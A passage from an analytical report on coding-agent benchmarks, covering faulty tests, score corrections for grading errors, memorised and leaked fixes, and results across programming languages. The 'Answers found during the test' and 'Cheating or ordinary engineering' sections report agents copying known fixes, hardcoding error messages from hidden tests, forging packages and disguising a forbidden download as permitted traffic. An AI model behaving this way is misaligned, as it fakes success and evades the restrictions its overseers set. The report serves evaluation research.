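| 85 that five submissions all failed | 35% (Brand and Denain's rate) | 30 | 6% |
| The same 85 | 59.4% (OpenAI's rate) | 50 | 10% |
| 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | 59.4% (OpenAI's rate) | 82 | 16.4% |

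The higher rate is unlikely to be due to chance. Finding 14 invalid tasks in a sample of 40 is compatible with a true rate of roughly 22% to 50%, which is below 59.4%. Brand and Denain also say they were deliberately strict, calling one task invalid because the issue mentioned negative hours but the tests included negative minutes. OpenAI's larger teams probably noticed more unfair tests, because these are easy to miss unless someone thinks of a correct patch that the test would reject.

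Neither group examined the tasks that models usually solve, and the rate found among failures does not apply to them. In SWE-Gym, Zhang and colleagues found that 74% of the tasks their small model never solved had a test that rejects correct patches, compared with 20% of the tasks it solved some of the time. This difference is expected, because unfair tests cause failures. An audit of failures will therefore find many flawed tasks, and the proportion is likely to be higher when the failures come from a stronger model.

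Aggarwal and Hu had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, review all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Each model read the issue and its tests, but not the reference patch, and was asked whether every reasonable fix by a competent developer would pass. A task counted as overspecified only if both models answered no. On tasks that people had already classified, this method caught 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 117 tasks, or 23%. The thirty best submissions on the public leaderboard solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the rest.

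The low success rate alone doesn't show that the tests are unfair, since the flagged tasks might be harder. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had a model loosen the tests wherever the tests required something the issue left open, then regraded 2,186 failed patches, of which 61% passed. But loosening any test will let more patches through. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches for those tasks passed, and many of those they inspected were incomplete fixes. The share of the 2,186 patches that were unfairly rejected is therefore probably below 61%, but still likely large.

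The 23% is higher than OpenAI's 16.4% partly because Aggarwal and Hu use a broader definition. They flag a task if even one reasonable patch would fail, while OpenAI looked for flaws that make a task nearly impossible. Brand and Denain's range now looks too low on either definition. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark still lists that range under the label "Flawed".

### The replacement had the same problem

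Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended in place of SWE-bench Verified, has larger tasks and includes a list of requirements in each prompt. In July OpenAI published an audit of that benchmark too. An automated filter checked the prompts, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Two separate reviews of those 286 tasks followed.

In the first review, agents built on Codex investigated each task inside its repository, where they could run the tests and read nearby code. This helped separate details a developer could have worked out from details nobody could have known. OpenAI repeated each investigation several times, and a researcher then read the summaries and made the final decision. The review found 200 broken tasks, 27.4% of the benchmark.

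In the second review, five experienced engineers looked at every flagged task and formed an opinion from the prompt, the tests and the reference patch before seeing the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. The two reviews agreed on the type of fault in 74% of cases and disagreed most about low-coverage tests. The engineers named these as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Both reviews' counts leave out any broken task that the filter missed.

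OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. It didn't name a replacement but asked for new benchmarks that experienced developers would write for the purpose.

Scale AI's figures are similar, although it made the benchmark and so had some reason to find fewer faults. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, and in about half of these the main problem was the grading software. In another 190, or 26% of all tasks, the main problem was an unstated requirement, a contradiction between prompt and tests, or tests that check too little. These problems roughly match OpenAI's four groups.

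OpenAI also reports that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model can only score that high by passing some of the broken ones. A score of 80.3% is 587 tasks, and by the agent-assisted count only 531 are sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. By the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105.

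Part of the explanation is that "broken" tasks include ones that are too easy to pass as well as ones that are too hard. A low-coverage test doesn't stop a model from passing. Excluding the tasks whose main fault is low coverage leaves 170 broken tasks by the agents' count and 180 by the engineers', which raises the ceiling to about 77% or 75%, respectively. The best model still passed at least 26 to 36 more tasks than those ceilings allow.

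Tests that reject many correct patches but accept some can explain part of the remainder. Dan and colleagues repaired the instructions of 27 tasks. For 18 of these, no agent they had tried on the old version had succeeded, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18. At least one agent had already solved each of the other nine despite the faulty instructions. Some models had also copied the real fix from the project's history, which the benchmark had left in their working environment.

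A high score on this benchmark doesn't show that its tasks are sound. The model's patches could be correct more or less often than its 80.3% score indicates, and finding out which requires counting both the correct patches that the tests reject and the incorrect ones they accept.

### Correcting a score for grading errors

In May 2026, Datacurve tried to count how often SWE-Bench Pro's tests misjudge patches. It drew 30 of the benchmark's tasks at random and ran ten model configurations on each task three times, for a total of 900 trials. A language model judged whether each patch solved the problem. According to VentureBeat, the tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. Datacurve's website gives these figures as 8% and 25%.

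The 24% and 8.5% figures must both be shares of all trials, though "24% of the time" could also be read as 24% of correct patches, which would lead to a very different correction. If 24% were a share of correct patches and 8.5% a share of wrong ones, the overall rate of disagreement between the tests and the judge would be a weighted average of the two and could not exceed 24%. VentureBeat reports that they disagreed on 32% of trials, which is almost exactly the sum of the two figures.

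This makes the correction simple. The observed pass rate consists of correct patches that passed plus false positives. The true success rate consists of correct patches that passed plus false negatives. Subtracting one from the other gives

**true rate = observed rate − false positives + false negatives**

with every term a percentage of all trials. Suppose an agent makes 200 attempts and passes 100. At Datacurve's rates, 17 of the 200 are false positives and 48 are false negatives:

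| | Correct patch | Wrong patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| Tests fail | 48 | 52 | 100 |
| Total | 131 | 69 | 200 |

Subtracting the wrong patches that passed and adding the correct ones that failed gives a true success rate of 50 − 8.5 + 24 = 65.5%. In this example, failing the tests is very weak evidence that a patch is wrong, since nearly half of the patches that fail are correct. Passing is more informative, but about one in six patches that pass is wrong.

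Adding 15.5 points to every score on the leaderboard would be a mistake, because both kinds of error change with the agent. Datacurve averaged its rates over ten configurations, several of them much weaker than the best model of July. An agent that scores 80.3% fails only 19.7% of its trials, so false negatives cannot make up 24% of the total.

The effective sample is also smaller than 900, because the trials cover only 30 tasks and errors cluster by task. A test that requires an unstated function name, for example, can reject many patches for the same task. In the extreme case, every trial on some tasks would be a false negative and no trial on the others would be. The 24% would then amount to about seven of the 30 tasks, and the true figure for the benchmark could be anywhere from about 12% to 41%.

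Datacurve used a model as the judge, so any mistake the model made counts as a test error. Using the same method on its own new benchmark, DeepSWE, Datacurve reported 0.3% false positives and 1.1% false negatives. These low rates are somewhat reassuring, because an unreliable judge would have disagreed with the DeepSWE tests more often. But DeepSWE competes directly with SWE-Bench Pro, and Datacurve's main business is making training data for coding models. Its finding that SWE-Bench Pro's tests are unreliable and its own are nearly perfect therefore needs independent confirmation.

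OpenAI's audit and Dan and colleagues' repairs support the claim about SWE-Bench Pro. The claim about DeepSWE has held up less well. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 4,487 passing trials from five benchmarks, including DeepSWE. For each trial, an agent searched for a requirement in the prompt that the patch might break and wrote a test for it. A test counted only if the reference patch passed it, the patch from the trial failed it, and a second agent agreed that the behaviour was required by the prompt. By this standard, 34.4% of the passing trials were wrong, and the overall resolve rate fell from 50.6% to 33.2%.

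In one of their DeepSWE examples, the agent's patch is hard to defend. The task involves saving compressed snapshots of a running program, and a test checks that one compressed file is shorter than another. The patch cut the end off the file, so it was no longer a valid compressed file. In another example, the patch fails only if someone assigns a list to a reversed copy of itself. Many working programs contain bugs this obscure, so some of the 34.4% probably reflects a stricter standard than a human reviewer would apply. The method can only lower scores, because Yao and colleagues did not look for correct patches among the failures.

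Yu and colleagues had models write new tests for SWE-bench Verified, covering code near the fix that the original tests never ran. They also had models invent plausible but wrong patches, and then wrote tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the top thirty submissions, or about 20%. Adding tests can only lower scores, just as Aggarwal and Hu's loosening of tests can only raise them.

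Both studies regraded the agent TRAE running the model Doubao-Seed-Code, so the formula can be applied to its results. TRAE's official score was 78.8%, or 394 tasks. Yu and colleagues' stronger tests reject 83 of those patches (16.6% of the benchmark), while Aggarwal and Hu's looser tests accept 45 patches that had failed (9%). The corrected score is 78.8 − 16.6 + 9 = 71.2%.

The corrected figure is rough. Aggarwal and Hu treat their 45 as an upper limit because a loosened test may accept a wrong patch. Nobody has run those 45 through the stronger tests. Yu and colleagues tried to remove tests that fit only the reference patch, but models wrote the new tests and judged which invented patches were wrong, so some of the 83 rejected patches may be correct. Correcting only for false positives would give TRAE 62.2%, and correcting only for false negatives would give it 87.8%.

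## Memorised and leaked solutions

The fixes for most benchmark tasks are public, so an agent can submit a correct patch without working out the fix itself. Its model may have memorised the fix in training, a problem known as contamination. Or the agent may find the fix while working on the task, either online or in its copy of the project. Cutting off internet access prevents online lookups but doesn't affect what the model has memorised, so the two problems need different remedies.

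### Probing for memorised fixes

Before OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it tested three models for contamination: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 questioned each model about each task, using the task description, the tests and the reference patch, and could try different prompts over 15 turns. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new task-specific information the answer contained. Where the evidence of contamination looked strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

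OpenAI published one example for each model:

- **GPT-5.2** received a task number and part of a sentence from a Django issue about a needless database query when a login has no username. It named the right file and function and wrote the two lines that the real fix adds.
- **Claude Opus 4.5** received a short description of a change to astropy. It named the file and function, and quoted a comment and four lines of code that the fix had removed.
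- **Gemini 3 Flash** received only a task number. It described the bug, in which Django accepted usernames ending in a line break, and gave the old and new versions of both affected lines.

Gemini's answer is the clearest evidence, because its prompt contained nothing it could infer the fix from. The lines that Opus 4.5 quoted were in astropy until the fix deleted them. The model could have learned them from any older copy of the library, and an agent working on the task would see them in the code. GPT-5.2 recalled the right two lines but put them too early in the function. The real fix first checks whether the login supplies the username under another name, such as an email field. GPT-5.2's version exits before that check, so it would reject some valid logins.

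These probes show that the models were trained on some of the material, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI doesn't report how many fixes each model could reproduce, or how many of those tasks it would otherwise have failed. The username fix changes only the end of two short search patterns, and a good model could probably find it without having memorised it. Memorisation helps more when the tests require an unstated detail, such as a new parameter called edit_only in another Django task. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it recalled a parameter of that name from around Django 4.1. A failed probe doesn't rule out memorisation, since a different prompt might have produced the answer.

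In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to count the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models have memorised. They revealed each issue to a model piece by piece, and human experts checked its answers for details it had not yet been given. Every model they tested showed clear signs of recall on more than 65% of tasks, and recalled parts of the patch or tests on more than 18%. The 18% figure is better evidence of memorised answers, because the 65% figure includes tasks where the model only named the right file or function, which it can often guess from general training on Django code.

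Some of the strongest evidence of contamination concerns HumanEval, an older benchmark that tests models on single functions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports an experiment on base models, which have been through only the first stage of training. The models answered a HumanEval problem and then continued writing. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next problems in order, with their official solutions and an original spelling mistake. It reproduced 96% of the benchmark, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. Marking all the reproduced problems as wrong cuts ERNIE's score from 100% to under 4%. That is a lower limit on its ability, since it could presumably solve some of them without having seen the answers.

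### How much memory adds to a score

Ideally, researchers would give one model two equally difficult sets of tasks, one from before its training and one from after. Experiments in 2026 only approximate this. *EvoOtter* (2026) compares results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on older and newer tasks from SWE-rebench, a growing collection of GitHub issues. The model had to write a test that reproduces each bug, but did not have to fix it. It succeeded on 78 of 162 tasks from before its training cutoff (48.1%) and 124 of 227 from after it (54.6%). Contamination should have produced the opposite pattern, but the newer tasks may have been easier. With samples of this size, the result is also compatible with a drop of about three points.

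Chen and colleagues avoided the problem of unequal difficulty by disguising the same tasks. They gave the project's files, classes and functions plausible new names, reordered parts of the code, and rewrote the code around the bug without changing its behaviour. They also reworded the issue, but kept the bug and the tests the same.

| Model | Original tasks | Disguised tasks | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
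| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

The Gemini model attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of recall, which may explain its larger drop. For the other three models, changing the names caused most of the drop, while rewording the issue made little or no difference. Chen and colleagues analysed the steps of two models and found that both spent over 80% of their extra steps exploring the project. In one Django task, an agent took 217 steps instead of 37 to produce the same patch.

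Disguising a project removes some of the advantage of remembering a fix and some of the advantage of knowing the project. A human Django developer would also slow down if every familiar name changed. Knowing Django is useful to someone whose software runs on it, but it doesn't help with a company's private code.

The substitute names may also make the code harder to understand. Chen and colleagues checked this with 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and the model solved 17.27% of them (19 tasks) with or without the disguise. This check is weak because the sample is small. With the disguise, the model lost about a quarter of its successes on SWE-bench Verified, and the same proportional loss here would be four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide.

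Even tasks written from scratch may soon become familiar to models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeats an experiment that changed the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. The changes may have made the tasks harder, so these drops alone don't prove contamination. But on 9 of 63 tasks in another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output also referred to apparent hidden grading rules. This happened on only one task with its predecessor, Kimi K3.

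Finding a benchmark in a model's training data wouldn't show how much it affected the model's score. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that including a single copy of a mathematics benchmark in the training data of small models improved their results on it, but further training on fresh data reduced the benefit. The effect on a large coding model could therefore depend on how often a fix appeared in its training data and what it was trained on afterwards.

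### Answers found during the test

*SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) lists strict prevention of contamination among the benchmark's principles. In OpenAI's probes, models recalled less of this benchmark than of SWE-bench Verified, and none recited a complete patch. But the stored copy of each project included its later history, which contained the real fix.

Datacurve's May 2026 audit also found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 took the fix from this history in over 12% of the runs it reviewed. According to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026), these runs made up about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. The write-up of Shi's talk gives the same two percentages but describes them as attempts to recover a fix. It reports about 1% for Gemini models and no cases for GPT models.

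The two descriptions aren't interchangeable, because an attempt may find nothing and an agent that finds the fix may still fail the task. ProPakistani's version is at least consistent with the figure of 12%. If copied fixes made up 12% of all runs and 25% of passes, Opus 4.6 passed about half of its runs. The same calculation gives Opus 4.7 a pass rate of about two-thirds. Both rates are believable for these models.

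Later models looked up answers far more often. Jain's post for the coding-tool company Cursor, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes an audit of 731 SWE-bench Pro runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort. In 63% of the runs that passed, the model had retrieved the known fix, usually from the web. When Cursor removed the stored history, restricted internet access and ran the benchmark again, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

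That drop is much smaller than you would expect from the amount of copying. Opus 4.8 had passed about 637 tasks, around 401 of them with a retrieved fix, but it lost only about 103 without those sources. If all the losses came from the copied tasks, it could solve roughly three-quarters of them anyway. Dan and colleagues report a similar pattern from their repair of SWE-bench Pro. A leading model had copied the reference solution on 351 tasks it solved, and it still solved 237 of them (68%) once GitHub was blocked.

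Some of the lost points may also be due to tests that accept the real fix but reject other correct patches. Restricting internet access also removes documentation that an agent might legitimately use. But the 73.0% may still include fixes that the model remembered from training.

The effect varied widely between models. On SWE-bench Pro, the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell by 20.7 points, while Opus 4.6's fell by less than one point. That small drop is hard to reconcile with a quarter of Opus 4.6's passes being copied, unless the model could solve nearly all those tasks itself or copied less in Cursor's set-up. The prompt may also affect how often agents copy, as Jain notes that telling them to keep working without stopping led to more attempts to find the answer.

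Access to the sources can also make progress look larger than it is. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, Opus 4.8 at maximum effort scored 14.8 points above Opus 4.6 with the sources, but only 6.0 points above without them. Raising Opus 4.8's effort from high to maximum added 8.1 points with the sources and 2.8 without them. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 lost one to four points when Cursor restricted access.

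### Cheating or ordinary engineering

Programmers often look for existing fixes. If a library's maintainers have already solved a problem, a developer would normally use their solution rather than waste time writing another. In one case that Jain describes, the test machine had a newer version of a program that no longer contained the bug. The agent inferred that a fix existed and went looking for it. This is a sensible response if the instructions only ask for a working patch.

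Unclear rules can excuse an agent for using a public fix, but other behaviour is harder to defend. One agent obtained the hidden tests and wrote the exact error message they checked for into its code, which improves the grade without helping to solve the user's problem. Dan and colleagues found that some agents without internet access forged software packages they couldn't download. In one run, Gemini disguised a forbidden download request as permitted traffic, which unclear rules can't excuse.

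A score that includes copied fixes doesn't measure how well an agent handles a bug nobody has fixed. Jain makes the same distinction. Access to history and the internet is reasonable when a benchmark is meant to test how agents use a project's surroundings, but the people running it should decide this in advance and report it.

### Defences and their costs

No single defence deals with both memory and lookup without a substantial cost.

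| Defence | Against memorised fixes | Against lookup | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected tasks | Until models train on them | Weak, as the fixes are public | Difficulty varies between batches |
| Tasks written from scratch | Until models train on them | Strong while solutions stay private | Expert time |
| Private code | Strong while it stays private | Strong | Outsiders can't inspect the tasks |
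| Stripped history | None | Closes one source | Loses useful background if cut too far |
| Blocked network | None | Closes online sources | No documentation or new packages |
| Zero scores for copying | None | Removes the reward | Also penalises agents that could have solved the task |

Automated collection is the easiest way to get many new tasks. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) lists 1,565 tasks from 164 projects in SWE-bench-Live and more than 21,000 tasks in SWE-rebench. Both draw on recent GitHub issues, but as companies train new models, those models are more likely to have seen the tasks in training. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) points out that the supply of tasks also depends on the pace of software development, and proposes using models to generate new tasks from past fixes. Scores on different batches are also hard to compare. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of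 SWE-bench Verified but only 17.27% of the 110 newer SWE-rebench tasks, and nobody knows how much of that gap is due to memorisation and how much to harder tasks.

Writing tasks from scratch is much slower. Cognition reports spending 40 hours per task on FrontierCode, or 6,000 hours for its original 150 tasks. Keeping the tasks private makes them useful for longer, but it also prevents outsiders from looking for the kinds of faults that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro.

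Stripping a repository's history takes relatively little away from agents. Epoch AI removes only what came after the original issue, so agents can still see how the older code developed. It also runs SWE-bench Verified without network access.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, made similar changes to SWE-bench Pro. Its version, described in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, hides the original history until grading and blocks access to GitHub. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, compared with the 53.4% Anthropic had reported, and Opus 4.5 scored 51.4%, compared with 51.6%. GPT-5.4 scored 54.7% in Codex and 50.5% in the simpler harness that CAIS uses for its main results, both below the 57.7% OpenAI had reported.

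These differences don't show how much the new restrictions changed the scores, because CAIS gives no results from the same set-up without them. Some of the differences may come from the harness. Still, Opus 4.6's score didn't drop, which is consistent with Cursor's result. CAIS also warns that stronger models may find other ways around its restrictions.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, lets agents use the internet in its version of FrontierCode 2.0 but scores a run zero if the agent copies the answer. According to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, Cognition's scanner checks the log of each run. A run automatically scores zero if the agent opened the original pull request. If a passing run shows less certain signs of copying, such as a download from a copy of the project, Claude Opus 5.5 reviews it.

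Artificial Analysis has a model review every passing run on Terminal-Bench 4.1. Agents may install packages and read documentation, and they keep their score if they search for a solution, find nothing and then solve the task themselves. The company's *Coding Agent Benchmarks* page also gives each agent's reward hacking rate, the share of all attempts that passed but then received zero for breaking these rules. An agent that often searches for solutions but never finds one would have a rate of zero.

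Giving copied solutions a score of zero preserves normal internet use, but it can badly understate an agent's ability, so it makes more sense as a deterrent than as a measure of skill. Opus 4.8 scored 73.0% on SWE-bench Pro without access to the fixes, but it would have scored about 32% with access if Cursor had given zero to every solution it copied.

Dan and colleagues block all network access except the connection to the model. With the network open, 32 of 642 runs by Claude Opus 5 had contacted sites that host code, and 25 had downloaded the project they were working on. The researchers also grade each patch in a fresh copy of the project, because forged packages had passed when the grader used the agent's working environment.

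Engineers spent 404 hours reviewing suspicious tasks. When they repaired a task, a second engineer had to solve it from the new instructions without seeing the original version or the reference patch. The resulting SWE-Bench Pro V2 has 642 tasks, and Opus 5 solves all but four of them. Looking up the fixes can't explain that score, but memorisation still could, because the fixes are older than the models and the repairs didn't change the reference solutions.

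## Programming languages other than Python

Every task in SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified comes from one of 12 Python projects. Many companies write most of their software in other languages, such as Java, C++, Go or TypeScript, and an agent that reliably fixes bugs in Django might struggle with code in those languages.

### Why Python might be a special case

Python starts running a program without checking all of it first, so a misspelled name causes an error only when the program reaches that line. C, C++, Go, Java and Rust need a compiler, which translates the code before any of it runs and stops if it finds an error. These languages also have static types, which means that the kind of value each variable may hold is set before the program runs. The compiler rejects code that puts text where a number belongs.

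In Java, an error in code that the tests never run can still stop the project from compiling and make the whole patch fail, whereas in Python it could go unnoticed. But the compiler also shows where a change has made the code inconsistent, which helps an agent that can build the project and read the messages. A model that writes its patch in one go, as Claude 2 did in the first SWE-bench experiments, must meet the same strict rules without seeing those messages.

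Just getting a project to build can be hard. Large projects rely on build tools that download libraries, set the compiler's options and process files in the right order. A build may take many minutes, and slow tests leave an agent fewer chances to correct itself before it hits a limit. Models were presumably also trained on less code in some languages than in Python.

### The gap in 2025

*Multi-SWE-bench*, released in April 2025, was an early attempt to measure the difference. It has 2,132 tasks in Python, Java, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust, C and C++, divided into three levels of difficulty. Sixty-eight expert annotators helped select the tasks. With one harness, OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, resolved 48.2% of the Python tasks, 21.1% of the Java tasks and 5.8% of the TypeScript tasks.

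Compiler strictness and a lack of training data don't explain this pattern very well. Java is at least as strict as TypeScript, which adds static types to JavaScript, yet o1 did far better in Java. TypeScript is also among the most popular languages on GitHub, so a model would have seen it often.

The Python tasks also had an advantage unrelated to the language. They are the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had already screened. That screening doubled GPT-4o's score, so a difference in screening alone could produce a large gap.

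Multi-SWE-bench's annotators did their own checks but seem to have missed some unfair tests. In September 2025 the project added hints to every task, describing variables that the tests and the fix introduce, according to a copy of its notes on GitHub Analytics. Agents tested in April did not have these hints, and some probably failed because they chose a different name. The problem can be worse in compiled languages, where one unknown name may stop a whole group of tests from compiling.

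SWE-bench Multilingual, also from 2025, is smaller and has no Python tasks. Kabir Khandpur, who built it with the SWE-bench team, chose 300 tasks from 42 projects in C, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, PHP, Ruby and Rust. He left out issues without enough detail and tests that would reject a valid solution. He also left out about 30% of the candidate projects because they would not build locally or took too long to build or test. This made the benchmark practical to run but removed many of the projects where slow or awkward builds would hurt an agent most.

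Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43% of these tasks with the SWE-agent harness, compared with 63% of SWE-bench Verified. This 20-point gap is smaller than either of o1's, though the model, harness and tasks all differ.

### Language, project, difficulty or harness

Success rates may differ between languages because some languages have harder tasks. Kabir had no human ratings of difficulty, so the analysis used the length of the reference patch as a rough guide. Rust had the highest success rate even though its patches were longer on average than those in other languages, so the data don't suggest that Rust's rate was high because its tasks were small. However, patch length is a poor measure of difficulty, since a two-line fix can take a day to find.

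The agent's success rate varies at least as much between projects in the same language as it does between languages. In PHP, it solved 9 of 13 tasks from the web framework Laravel but only 2 of 10 from Carbon, a date library. In Rust, it solved all 5 tasks from the command shell Nushell but 2 of 7 from Ruff, a Python code checker. In Go, 14 of the 42 tasks come from the web server Caddy, and the agent solved 2 of them. Without Caddy, Go's success rate rises from 31% to 39%, not far below the benchmark's average.

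Many early harnesses were also designed with Python in mind. Kabir quotes SWE-bench Multimodal, a paper on a related benchmark, which found that Agentless, Moatless and AutoCodeRover all start by locating the bug with software that parses the code's structure. This software has to handle each language's grammar, and many open-source harnesses supported only Python's. SWE-agent doesn't start with this fixed step, so its design is a less likely cause of the 20-point gap.

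Kabir also compared SWE-agent's actions in successful and failed runs and found almost the same mix, which suggested that the model, rather than the harness, limited performance. This is weak evidence, because a harness that hindered every run equally would give the same result. A better test would run several harnesses on the same tasks.

Memorised fixes could also have widened the gap by raising the Python score. Within SWE-bench Multilingual, the age of an issue made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 42% of issues from 2021 or earlier, 46% of those from 2024 and 7 of the 16 from 2025. These results give no obvious sign that it remembered the older fixes in these languages, but they don't show whether it remembered fixes from Django.

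### Go at 37%, Rust at 75%

The newest scores by language come from *SWE-Trail* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a November paper about collecting training examples for coding agents. The researchers trained a base model with 124 billion parameters, well below the leading models in ability, on 1,500 recorded agent runs. They repeated the training three times and tested each model once on all 300 tasks, using the OpenHands harness. The table compares the average for their main method with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results.

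| Language | Tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | Li and colleagues' model, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and C++ | 42 | 28.6% | 69.0% |
| Go | 42 | 31.0% | 37.3% |
| JavaScript and TypeScript | 43 | 34.9% | 68.2% |
| Ruby | 44 | 43.2% | 64.4% |
| PHP | 43 | 48.8% | 72.1% |
| Java | 43 | 53.5% | 72.9% |
| Rust | 43 | 58.1% | 75.2% |
| All | 300 | 42.7% | 65.7% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores are spread fairly evenly between 29% and 58%. In the newer results, every language group except Go is between 64% and 75%. C and C++, the lowest-scoring group in 2025, gained 40 points, while Go gained six.

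The amount of training data probably doesn't explain this. Of the 300 issues behind the recorded runs, nearly a third were in Python, three were in C and none were in Ruby, yet the model solved 69% of the C tasks and 64% of the Ruby tasks. The base model had seen far more code in its earlier training, and the mix of languages there may have been quite different. But Go is widely used, and there is probably at least as much public code in Go as in Rust.

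With so few tasks per language, luck matters a good deal. If the tasks were a random sample of all suitable tasks in a language, the usual 95% margin of error for a success rate p on n tasks would be about

**1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)**

At a success rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is 28 percentage points for the 12 C++ tasks, 18 for the 30 C tasks and 15 for the 44 Ruby tasks. Testing three trained models makes the result on each task more reliable, but it doesn't increase the number of tasks. The differences between Ruby, Java, PHP and Rust in the last column are all small enough to be chance.

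Rust's lead over Go is 38 points with a margin of error of about 20, so the true difference is probably between 18 and 57 points. Picking the highest and lowest of nine languages after seeing the results exaggerates the gap, but probably not by enough to explain it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also did much better in Rust than in Go.

Both models attempted the same tasks, though, so the agreement shows only that these 42 Go tasks are harder for agents than these 43 Rust tasks, not that Go itself is harder. The formula assumes that each task is drawn independently, but the Go tasks come from just five projects.

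Go's score of 37.3% is just under 16 of its 42 tasks, and 14 of those 42 come from Caddy. If Li and colleagues' model had failed all the Caddy tasks, it would have solved about 56% of the other 28, compared with 70% of the tasks in all the other languages. That 14-point gap is within the margin of error for 28 tasks. Caddy and bad luck could therefore explain all of Go's poor result, but so could some real difficulty with Go.

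SWE-PolyBench, another collection from 2025, has 1,017 JavaScript tasks, enough to reduce the margin of error to three points. It also has 729 tasks in TypeScript, 165 in Java and 199 in Python. Comparing other languages with these Python tasks is fairer than using the ones in SWE-bench Verified, because they come from the same collection. But its 2,110 tasks come from only 21 projects, so it would still be hard to tell whether a difference in scores was due to the language or the projects.

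### Screenshots and local conventions

SWE-bench Multimodal has 480 tasks based on JavaScript projects, whose issues include visual elements such as screenshots. Claude Mythos 5, a June 2026 model, scored 54.9% on it and 92.2% on SWE-bench Multilingual, according to jc-aiwiki, a site that summarises Anthropic's system card for the model.

JavaScript is probably not the reason for the lower Multimodal score. Mythos 5 failed about 23 of the 300 Multilingual tasks. If it had failed the 43 JavaScript and TypeScript tasks there as often as it failed Multimodal tasks, they would account for 19 of the 23 failures, leaving four for the other seven languages together. More likely, the agent has trouble working out a fault from a picture, or the tests reject some correct patches. We can't tell which from the score alone.

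Human languages cause a different kind of difficulty. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on problems that arise when software handles Arabic, Chinese, Czech, German, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Serbian, Spanish or Turkish. Each language has 30 tasks, most of which require a short script rather than a change to a large repository. Native-speaking programmers wrote most of the tasks, usually from problems they had met at work.

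In one task, the agent has to fit Japanese log messages into a display 40 columns wide. Most Japanese characters occupy two columns and some invisible marks occupy none, so counting characters gives the wrong width. A standard method of normalizing text would also replace certain characters with near-identical ones, changing messages that the user only wanted to reformat. The agent has to notice both problems without being told. Another task involves Czech typesetting, where a one-letter preposition must never end a line.

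The best model, GPT-5.5, passed 63.1% of its attempts, with Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 close behind. All three date from spring 2026, so the current best models may do better. Scores also varied by natural language, with GPT-5.5 passing 74% of its attempts in Spanish and none of the three getting much above 53% in Hindi.

Understanding the instructions does not seem to be the main problem. Kim and colleagues gave the three models English translations of the tasks in three of the languages, leaving the data and tests unchanged. The pass rate changed by at most seven points in the nine comparisons, and by less than five in six of them. They also cite an experiment in which translating SWE-bench into ten languages lowered the average score by only 1.3% in relative terms.

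Turning on the models' reasoning did not reliably help either. On 19 of the hardest tasks, it improved GPT-5.5's results but made no significant difference to the other two models' results. With reasoning on, the three models passed between 10.5% and 35.8% of attempts, compared with 60% to 65% on 19 hard tasks from the original, English-only Terminal-Bench. The agents may lack the local knowledge, or fail to apply it when nobody mentions it.

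Kim and colleagues deliberately test for things the instructions never mention, which would usually be a fault in SWE-bench. They try to keep this fair by requiring only unstated knowledge that ordinary adults or programmers in the country would have. When a task involves tax law, for example, the instruction has to identify the exact rules. The tasks went through two rounds of human review, and the team rejected about a quarter of those it reviewed.

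The 63.1% is still not an estimate of how often agents succeed at everyday programming in these countries, because prospective authors had to show that they could write tasks that are hard for language models, and fewer than one in ten passed.

### How much of the 2025 gap remains

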